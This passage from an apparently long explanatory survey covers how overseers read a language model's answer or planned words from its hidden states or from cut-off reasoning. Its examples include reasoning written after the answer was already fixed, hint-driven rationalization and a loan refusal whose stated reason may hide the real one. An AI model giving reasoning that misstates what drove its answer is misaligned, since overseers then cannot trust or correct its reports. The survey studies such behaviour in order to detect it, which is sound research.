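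An early decision isn't always the final one. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' main tests, the decision read before the reasoning matched the one read at its end a little over 80% of the time. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, even though the car has to be there. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to predict the recommendation. In five of six runs where Qwen3-8B went on to recommend driving, the readout just before the recommendation was "walk". Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. But the tool may simply have been wrong, since there were only six runs and it missed "walk" in 5 of 16 cases even when the readout covered the recommendation itself.

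### Forecasts that reasoning rarely changes

Forecasting is a harder test because the model has to infer an unknown outcome from evidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied two models that the company Eternis had trained to predict news events. A typical prompt contains a question, some background and several news articles, and the model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right.

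Probes trained on the smaller model to predict whether its forecast would turn out correct already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. These probes estimated how likely the model was to be right, not what it would answer.

To get the answer itself, they used forced answering on the larger model, inserting an empty reasoning section after the prompt so that it had to answer at once. On the main test set, this immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions. The model's stated confidence was also very similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

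The 67% match rate is hard to interpret. Some mismatches would occur even if reasoning made no difference, because these models generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different runs. In the smaller model, the most common answer accounted for at most 66% of runs with reasoning, at any level of randomness the researchers tried. But a match doesn't prove that the reasoning was for show, since a model's early guess can be the same answer that proper reasoning then produces. The small gain in accuracy and the persistence of wrong answers are better evidence that reasoning did little here. On two sets of questions from a different news source, the match rate fell to 64% and 56%.

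The pattern also does not hold for every task. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models did calculations that involved carrying digits, and the answer they would give if stopped usually became reliably correct only near the end of the written working.

For forecasts, Sarfati and colleagues found a practical use for the immediate answer. They took the model's eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities p_i to add up to 1, and measured how spread out they were by their entropy:

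H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If one answer has all the probability, H is 0. If two answers have half each, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. They divided the test questions into thirds by H:

| Spread of the immediate answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

A simple classifier, trained on H and similar measures, then decided which questions the model should answer at once and which it should reason about. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. An operator who only wants to know whether more reasoning is worthwhile can tell from the conclusion and the competing answers, without seeing the reasoning steps.

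### The reason is still missing

Suppose a probe predicts "refuse" after the model has read a loan application, and the model then writes three paragraphs about the applicant's debts. The overseer has learned that a refusal was coming and that the paragraphs may be a justification after the fact. (Cox and colleagues point out that this isn't always a fault, since a model that is right at the start may do better to keep its first answer than to follow a mistake in its reasoning.) But the overseer can't tell whether the debts or the postcode led to the refusal. The probe is unlikely to show this because the method averages over every refusal in the training data, whatever the cause of each.

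An overseer can look for a cause by changing the input and running the model again. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the smaller forecaster's prompts one at a time. In 460 cases, the removal moved the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of these, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt, measured by overlap in wording. Someone reading it would probably not have noticed that the article mattered. The correctness probe did shift in those 107 cases, and in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time, but the removal identified the article. This approach needs at least one extra run for each item an overseer suspects, and it doesn't show how the model used the item.

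Another way is to train the probe on a suspected cause. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, the researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without the planted hint, and labelled a run "motivated" if the hint had switched the model's answer to the hinted option. A probe trained on these labels gives an overseer part of the reason for an answer by detecting that the hint is about to decide it. This works because the researchers planted the hint, so they knew what to look for. A lender would first have to suspect the postcode, then build a set of applications that differ only in postcode.

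Reading the model's reason is harder still. Mendi and Bent used a probe on their model's hidden states to try to read why it thought an assistant should speak up, for instance to correct a factual error or define a term. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's output agreed well with the reason the model had written, but the probe might just have been picking up that text. Most of the agreement disappeared when they probed the hidden states before the reasoning began.

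## Reading the answer partway, from early layers or cut-off reasoning

A probe at the end of the prompt gives a single reading, before the model has written anything. To learn when the model settles on an answer, or whether the answer changes, an overseer has to take readings while the model works. Researchers can stop the model partway through its layers as it computes a token, or partway through its written reasoning, and see what answer it would give. They call both methods *early exit*.

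### Stopping at an early layer

The simplest way to read an early layer is the *logit lens*, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020 using OpenAI's GPT-2. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. Each layer ℓ adds an update F_ℓ to the hidden state:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called LayerNorm, before applying its output layer W. The final token scores are therefore

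scores = LayerNorm(h_ℓ + all remaining updates) W

and the logit lens simply leaves out the remaining updates:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W

In GPT-2, the predictions read from successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the model's final output. After the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", for example, an earlier layer predicted "autoreceptor" and later layers gave "autoregressive".

The method works less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in two of them, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had read last. They suggested two causes. The remaining layers may add something that isn't zero on average, and different layers may represent the same information in different directions. Their *tuned lens* corrects for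 both:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average missing update, and the matrix A_ℓ translates the layer's directions into those the output layer uses. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ, but not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, even when the model's output is wrong.

The tuned lens matched the model's final output much better than the logit lens. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most affected the lens, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately. They also used the predictions from successive layers to detect prompt injections (instructions planted in a text to hijack the model), often with near-perfect accuracy.

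Engineers had a different use for early layers, which was to save computation. In early-exit decoding, the model makes a prediction p_ℓ after each layer and stops at the first layer where its confidence passes a threshold λ. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses a common measure of confidence, the probability of the most likely answer:

C_ℓ = max_k p_ℓ(k), stop when C_ℓ > λ

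With λ = 0.9 and confidences of 0.40, 0.75 and 0.93 at the first three layers, the model would stop after the third.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* that newer generations of models offer fewer chances to save computation by stopping early, which they link to better training and designs that leave fewer layers redundant. Models above 20 billion parameters had more potential for early exit, as did models without specialised tuning, but most deployed models have had such tuning.

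The larger problem for oversight is that these methods read the model's prediction of the next token. That token is the answer after "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", but in the middle of a chain of thought it may be "so" or "twice", and even a perfect reading of it won't reveal the final answer. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 refinement, also picks up words the model may say later. These methods also give little warning, because the remaining layers of one pass take only a fraction of a second. To follow an answer through pages of reasoning, researchers usually stop the model at points along the text instead.

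### Making the model answer now

Forced answering needs no access to hidden states. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning partway, inserted the marker that ends its reasoning section, and wrote the start of the answer, so that only the letter of a multiple-choice option was missing. They then took the model's probabilities for the four letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. Repeating this at later and later points in the reasoning gives a series of answers, each with a confidence.

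Papers differ on when such a series shows that the model has committed to an answer. Suppose the forced answers to the example sum are 45, 49, 45, 49 and 49, where 49 is correct. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first cut at which the model gives the correct answer, which is the second cut here. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* says this shows only that the answer is available. It requires the answer to stay correct at every later cut, which puts commitment at the fourth. Under either definition, a model that gave 45 at every cut would count as uncommitted. To catch mistakes, an overseer should compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer, as Scalena and colleagues did.

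Scalena and colleagues measure confidence using only the first token of the answer, so their measure can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token. In one problem, the answer was 49, and the model's earlier candidates included 420 and 406. All three begin with the token "4", so a model that was confident of 420 would have looked confident of 49. They discarded runs where this happened.

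A forced answer may also be a guess that the model would never have given unprompted. An alternative is to let the model continue from each cut several times and count how often it reaches the same final answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) applies this method to three models on search problems with several valid solutions. The typical rate of agreement among continuations reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and problem size. But this method takes a lot of compute because it generates several complete continuations at every cut.

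### DeepSeek-R1 on easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied whether reasoning models keep writing out their deliberation after they have settled on an answer. They tested two large open models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

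At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways. They used forced answering. They also had a text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and name the option the model seemed likely to choose, or answer "N/A" if there was no sign yet. Finally, they trained an *attention probe* on the hidden states.

An attention probe reads the hidden states at all the tokens so far and learns which of them matter. In its simplest form, it takes the hidden states h_1 to h_t from one layer and gives token j the weight

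a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)

where training sets the vector q. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The probe uses them to average the hidden states,

z = Σ_j a_j h_j

and a linear classifier turns z into a probability for each option. If the reasoning contains "so the treaty must have come first", the hidden state at "first" might get a large weight and the one at "the" almost none. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on reasoning cut off at random points, so that it would work at any length.

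They averaged accuracy over all points in R1's responses to MMLU-Redux questions that the probe had not seen. The attention probe identified the eventual answer 87.98% of the time, while a linear probe on single tokens did so 31.85% of the time, not much better than guessing. They attribute the gap to the model not keeping its answer available at every token. Single-token probes worked for Cox and colleagues, who always read the last token before the reasoning, but the linear probe here had to work at any token in any text.

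A probe this flexible might compute the answer itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This check is weak, because a probe can't learn anything about the questions from random labels. The better evidence is that the real probe was trained on only a few thousand questions, too few to teach it 57 subjects, and that forced answering, which uses no probe, gave similar results.

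On MMLU-Redux, both the probe and forced answering predicted the eventual answer well from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues quantified the contrast by plotting accuracy against progress through the reasoning and measuring the difference between the slopes. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the whole reasoning and the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%, the average slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, a difference of 0.50.

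For R1, the gap between probe and monitor was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. With forced answering in place of the probe, the gaps were 0.505 and 0.010. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with probe gaps of 0.435 and 0.227, so its text seems to have lagged on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions as well.

The gap compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a gap of zero. The monitor was also instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The gap therefore reflects how long it took before an answer became apparent in the text. A reader free to use their own knowledge might have predicted R1's answers to easy questions much sooner.

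Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't show it. They add in *Reasoning Theater*, a summary on Goodfire's website, that they don't mean the model is being deceptive. One question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% as soon as the prompt ended, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

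Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's top prediction was option B, which fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1's reasoning considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to C. An overseer who had taken 90% confidence as proof that R1 had settled on an answer would have reported the wrong one.

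### Backtracking and stopping early

If a model writes "wait, that's wrong" when its answer was never in doubt, the text is misleading. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark each step where the reasoning backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Those responses contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The rates for GPT-OSS differed similarly, at 0.053 and 0.096.

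So the model changes course more often when it is unsure. A rate of about half hardly supports the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. Individual changes of course also didn't line up reliably with shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the length of the window.

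The probe was more useful for deciding when to stop. Its confidence closely matched how often it was right, at least for R1, so an operator can end the reasoning once the confidence passes a threshold and use the probe's answer. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Goodfire gives these results for a threshold of 95%:

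| Model | Questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy relative to full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The 100.8% probably amounts to one extra right answer among the 157 test questions. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 early lost about one right answer in thirty. That loss may be acceptable for a quiz but not for medical advice.

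### Answers that appear only at the end

Other researchers found no sign of the answer until the model had nearly finished. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built Tele-Lens, which works somewhat like the tuned lens, but they trained it to predict the final answer as well as upcoming tokens. A small network transforms one hidden state, and the model's output layer converts the result into token scores. They applied it to 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks.

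In one task, Parity, the models decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, counting through it in writing. After the second-to-last digit, Tele-Lens gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models (chance is 0.5). After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon", meaning their hidden states mostly support the next step or two and contain no precise plan for the whole solution.

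They did find early signals on easier tasks. On commonsense questions and MMLU, the readout's accuracy rose sharply near the start of the reasoning. But the early readout was less accurate than the same model's answers without reasoning, so they describe it as a rough gist. They could still use it to skip the reasoning when its confidence was high enough within the first five tokens. Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions, and its average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

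In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for the intermediate values as well as the answer. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the model wrote out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. All problems of one type had the same layout, so the researchers could train a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position.

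Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe recovered the value of the variable B in 50.5% of problems and that of A in 17.9%. During the reasoning, accuracy for both rose above 97%, and the probes could first read each value a few tokens before the model wrote it. Eight other models showed a similar pattern. In problems that included a variable the question didn't need, the probes recovered its value at most 44% of the time.

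Kudo and colleagues also patched in hidden states from a run on a different problem. Patching the written steps could switch the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the original question had little effect. The answer depended mostly on recent text, such as the last place where the model had written the value of B. This is good evidence that the model used its written steps. But the researchers kept the wording of those steps fixed during patching, so the test can't show whether the question's hidden states influence what the model writes.

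Decodable steps can be misleading without a test like this. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a bracket-matching task. Their probe recovered the number of brackets still open with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the problems right when it wrote out its reasoning.

### A sudden commitment in the middle

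Scalena and colleagues found that models commit to an answer somewhere between these extremes. They forced answers from three open models working on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Answers therefore tended to arrive in one jump, called the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B took 43% to 68%.

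To test whether the boundary matters, they randomly altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. When they altered 50%, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for numbers before the boundary and 72% for numbers after it. The later text clearly matters less, but altering half its numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs.

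Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so a reader shouldn't take a "wait" as evidence that the answer is still open. Boppana and colleagues found fewer changes of direction in confident responses, but they compared whole responses and asked Gemini to pick out genuine ones rather than counting opening words.

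Before the boundary, the model often favored a different answer. In GPT-OSS 20B's mathematics solutions, these mid-guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and solutions that contained them were more than twice as long as the rest (688 tokens versus 306). A high reading for one answer may therefore reflect a guess that the model will soon drop.

Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to tell these cases apart. It uses the hidden states of recent sentences to predict whether the model has no guess, a temporary guess or a final one, but not what the guess is. On GPT-OSS 20B's mathematics solutions, it detected the point where the model reached its final guess within two sentences in 92% of runs and fired too early in 6%. On tasks outside its training data, it fired too early in up to 21% of runs, depending on the model. An overseer could pair it with an answer probe to learn both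 the model's current guess and whether that guess is likely to last.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the questions are, as in Cox and colleagues' tests. R1 can recall a historical term in one pass, but counting digits takes many steps. Qwen3-32B scored close to chance on Parity when it had to answer without reasoning, which suggests that Tele-Lens wasn't missing an answer the model already had.

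Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and found that probes could generally read the answers to the same MMLU-Redux questions earlier in larger models. Kudo and colleagues studied models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A stronger model may not need to write out such short sums. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, worked through 21, 42 and 49 silently.

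Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the choice of model affects the timing more than task difficulty does. But they excluded every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, along with runs where reasoning added little confidence. This makes sense for a study of how reasoning changes answers, but it removes most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers. The two results are compatible, because difficulty may explain whether an answer is present from the start, while differences between models may explain how long the reasoning continues after an answer appears.

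The choice of reader also matters, because Tele-Lens reads one hidden state at a time and could miss an answer the model stored a few sentences earlier. Xu and colleagues' results suggest the information is concentrated in a few places. When they used Tele-Lens to estimate whether the model's answer was right, the five most confident positions in the reasoning gave an average AUROC of 0.69, and using 20 or 50 positions lowered it to about 0.63. An attention probe can find such positions. Han and colleagues found almost nothing with a single-token reader on a synthetic task, but later read final answers well on MMLU with a reader that pooled over the whole reasoning, though the model and the task also differed.

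A flat reading from a single-token probe is therefore weak evidence that the model is undecided. Forcing the model to answer at the same points is a useful check, because the model can then use information from all its earlier tokens. But in two of the mid-sized DeepSeek models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's accuracy held up. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the interruption made these models give an answer that fitted the calculation in progress.

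### What a series of answers leaves out

An overseer who reads the answer partway learns which answer is currently ahead and roughly when the model stopped changing it. The overseer can then end reasoning that no longer serves a purpose, or prepare to block an action before the model takes it. Like probing the model before it starts reasoning, reading the answer partway also helps the overseer judge whether the written steps produced the answer.

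When Llama 3.2 3B got a sum wrong, Kudo and colleagues often found that their probes had read the correct value at an earlier step. Someone debugging the model could start with the text where the probed value changed.

The readings don't show whether the reasoning was sound. *Drop the Act* separates the timing of an answer from the logic behind it: a valid proof may include a long restatement after the model has settled on its answer, while a short invalid proof may reach its answer only in the last line. An overseer who saw only when each model settled on its answer would have more reason to distrust the valid proof.

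Each reading shows only what the model would answer if it stopped at that point. A long series of readings may look like a record of the model's reasoning, but it leaves out the intermediate steps, such as working out 4 plus 17. Suppose the readings for the example sum are "no clear answer", 49 and 49. The model could have added up the bracket first or multiplied it out, and either method would fit these readings. Taking a reading after every token would only show more precisely when 49 first appeared.

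Scalena and colleagues found that Gemma 4 often gave intermediate results when forced to answer competition problems, such as 21 where the full calculation was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. The series of answers then contains 21 followed by 70, and a reader can't tell from it whether 21 was a step towards 70 or a wrong answer that the model abandoned.

The sentence at which the answer changes may not be the cause of the change. Suppose forced answers on a loan application switch from "approve" to "refuse" just after the model writes about the applicant's debts. This shows that the application and the reasoning up to that point were together enough to produce a refusal. But the model may already have been leaning towards refusal because of the applicant's postcode, which was in the application from the start, and may have brought up the debts for that reason.

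## Reading what a model plans to write

An overseer can force a model that is doing a sum to give its answer. A poem or a computer program has no final answer, so the closest thing to a conclusion may be a particular word that the model is going to write later. Researchers call this *planning* if the model represents the later word early and that representation shapes the words leading up to it. A planned word could then be more informative than a forced answer, because it would also reveal something about how the model chooses the words before it.

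### The rabbit and the habit

In the best-known example, a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The model might have written a plausible line and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to fit.

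To find out, the researchers broke the model's internal state down into *features*, which are directions that each tend to be active for one concept. They used a *transcoder*, a second network trained to imitate part of the model's computation using only a few features at a time. At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead (recounted in Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*).

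The experiment changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is what planning requires. "Like a starving" prepares the reader for an animal, while "a powerful" doesn't.

Jacopin (2026) reports in *Planning or Improvisation?* that steering towards a different word worked only at the line break. In a separate test on 25 random poems, the researchers inserted a feature for a word of their choice, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder missed the planned word or the model didn't plan one, and an overseer couldn't tell which.

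### Two conditions for a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, an early representation causes the model to write a specific word or concept more than one token later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

A model can meet the first condition without the second. After reading "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

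A probe for the planned word doesn't fully test even the first condition, because the model may not use the representation that the probe decodes. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning. Testing for forward planning therefore requires intervening on the representation. To test for backward planning, a researcher also has to check whether the words leading up to the new planned word suit it, since almost any intervention might change them somehow.

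(Usage varies. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call it forward planning when an early representation merely encodes properties of a later word, and call planning "successful" only if it also meets causal tests.)

Choosing between "a" and "an" is about the simplest case of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to plan "accountant" before it can choose "an". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

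Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. But in sentences that needed "a", changing the planned-word features had almost no effect, although there were about as many of these features as in the "an" sentences. The models seem to write "a" by default and to use the planned word mainly when it needs "an". A readout would have found the planned word in both kinds of sentence, even though the word influenced the article only in those that needed "an".

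Small models sometimes got the destination right and the route wrong. On a similar task about counting animals, they wrote "there are 1 dog".

### Rhymes that are readable but not used

A rhyme is a harder test because it comes several words later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They had each model complete rhyming couplets and used linear probes to try to predict the last word from the hidden state at a single position.

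The rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better in ordinary text than guesses based on how common each token was, but they did much better in couplets. In the largest model of each family, they did better at the line break than one token later, at the start of the new line. This advantage grew with model size, most clearly in Gemma 3, where it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

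This looks like a plan forming, but there is a simpler explanation. If the first line ends with "fright", a hidden state that merely records this word also reveals that the next line will probably end with something like "night". Ma and Rui therefore patched in hidden states from a couplet whose first line ended with a different word, such as "fear", and checked whether the new line took the other rhyme. They tried this at the last word of the first line and at the line break. The table gives the share of lines that switched when they patched every layer at once:

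| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. The others kept using the last word of the first line while they wrote the second. A monitor reading the line break in Llama 3.1 70B could have predicted many rhymes correctly from information that the model wasn't using.

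In Gemma 3 27B, the information moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this to five *attention heads*, which copy information from one position to another. Changing only what these five heads copied from the last word switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for patching the whole hidden state at the best single layer. These rates are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of couplets (the 95% interval around 63% runs from 48% to 78%), but the small sample can't explain the large difference from the other models.

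Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Pushing Gemma 2 2B towards the word "around" at the line break made it start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme hardly ever changed as intended. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still has the rhyme that the poem called for.

These features came from smaller transcoders than Anthropic's, and Jacopin had to find them in a different way, so they may have missed a plan that was there. Jacopin also used patching, which doesn't rely on features, replacing the whole hidden state at the line break with one from a poem that was identical except for the word ending the previous line. The new line had the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, against 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The two hidden states were measurably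 different, so the hidden state at the line break did contain information about how the previous line had ended, but this model didn't use it to choose its rhyme.

### Does the rhyme shape the line?

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines whose last words came from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and built steering directions from one family to another, as Cox and colleagues did. They steered at a single token, usually the last word of the first line, and let the model write the second line.

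In most models, steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended with the original one. The rest of the line often changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check whether the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. For example, a second line ending in "trick", to rhyme with "brick", became something like "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit the rhyme, the new last word should still have that rhyme more often than chance. It did in all 23 models, and lines written under steering led to the rhyme the model was steered toward about as often as ordinary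 lines led to the original.

The models also passed a version of the "a" or "an" test. For example, steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" as the answer to a question made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal among language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, found evidence of forward planning in couplets. They suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger Qwen-3 models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of only about 60% even for the 14-billion-parameter model.

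The test for backward planning compared a line the model wrote under steering with one it wrote normally. Both lines had their last word removed, and the model finished each while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to set up that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when finishing that line. It did so about equally often with both.

Their analysis of the features suggests how these models rhyme without planning the whole line. The rhyme has little influence on most of the second line that Qwen-3 14B writes. Near the end of that line, features that track how close the end is direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound to rhyme with. Strengthening these features early made most of the models rhyme more than two words too soon.

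Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation. The tests also differ. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line was still there and the steering continued, so the model could find the new rhyme whether or not the line had led up to it. A small amount of preparation would have been hard to detect. Maar and colleagues' test removes this help and is probably more sensitive, but it might also pick up effects of the poem's subject. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness and stars, and a second line on the same subject may lead to "light" without any planning. The steering direction might represent some of this subject matter as well as the sound.

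Many models most likely prepare for a rhyme over the last few words of a line, not over the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found some features for a specific word, such as "night", that became active just before a phrase like "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads usually mattered towards the end of the line. An overseer who reads a model's planned rhyme at the start of a line may therefore learn very little about most of the words that follow.

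### Planning and improvising in the same model

To classify individual predictions, Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning if it points to a later word and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one intermediate token, and removes the later word from the output. If suppressing the feature removes the word only immediately before the word would appear, they call this improvisation.

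They gave Gemma 2 2B the same carrot couplet, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the conditions for planning, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Haiku and Gemma both produced acceptable rhymes, so a reader couldn't have told from the poems alone which model had planned.

They also examined 60 short programming problems the model had solved. By their criteria, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and they left the rest unclassified. One problem was to sort a list by the second element of each item, which has index 1 in Python. The model's code contained "key=lambda x: x[1]". Features for the "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma before "key". When they suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, leaving out the sorting rule.

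The "1" also shows how little a planned token can reveal. An overseer who read it at the comma would not know whether it was an index, a quantity or part of a larger number. They would need to know that the model was about to sort by the second element, which they could not learn from the token.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, and the formula contains "(n+2)". They traced the plan for this "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instruction. But the model processes text from left to right, so at that point it had read only that it should write a function to find something, and it couldn't yet have been planning this formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a different, incorrect method, so the feature evidently mattered. A feature can therefore meet all of their conditions without representing a plan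 for the task.

The version of Gemma 2 2B without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the "2" and a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign, the model got the formula right. A list of planned tokens may therefore include competing tokens, as with "rabbit" and "habit", and won't necessarily show which one the model will write.

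### Predicting length, animals and other properties

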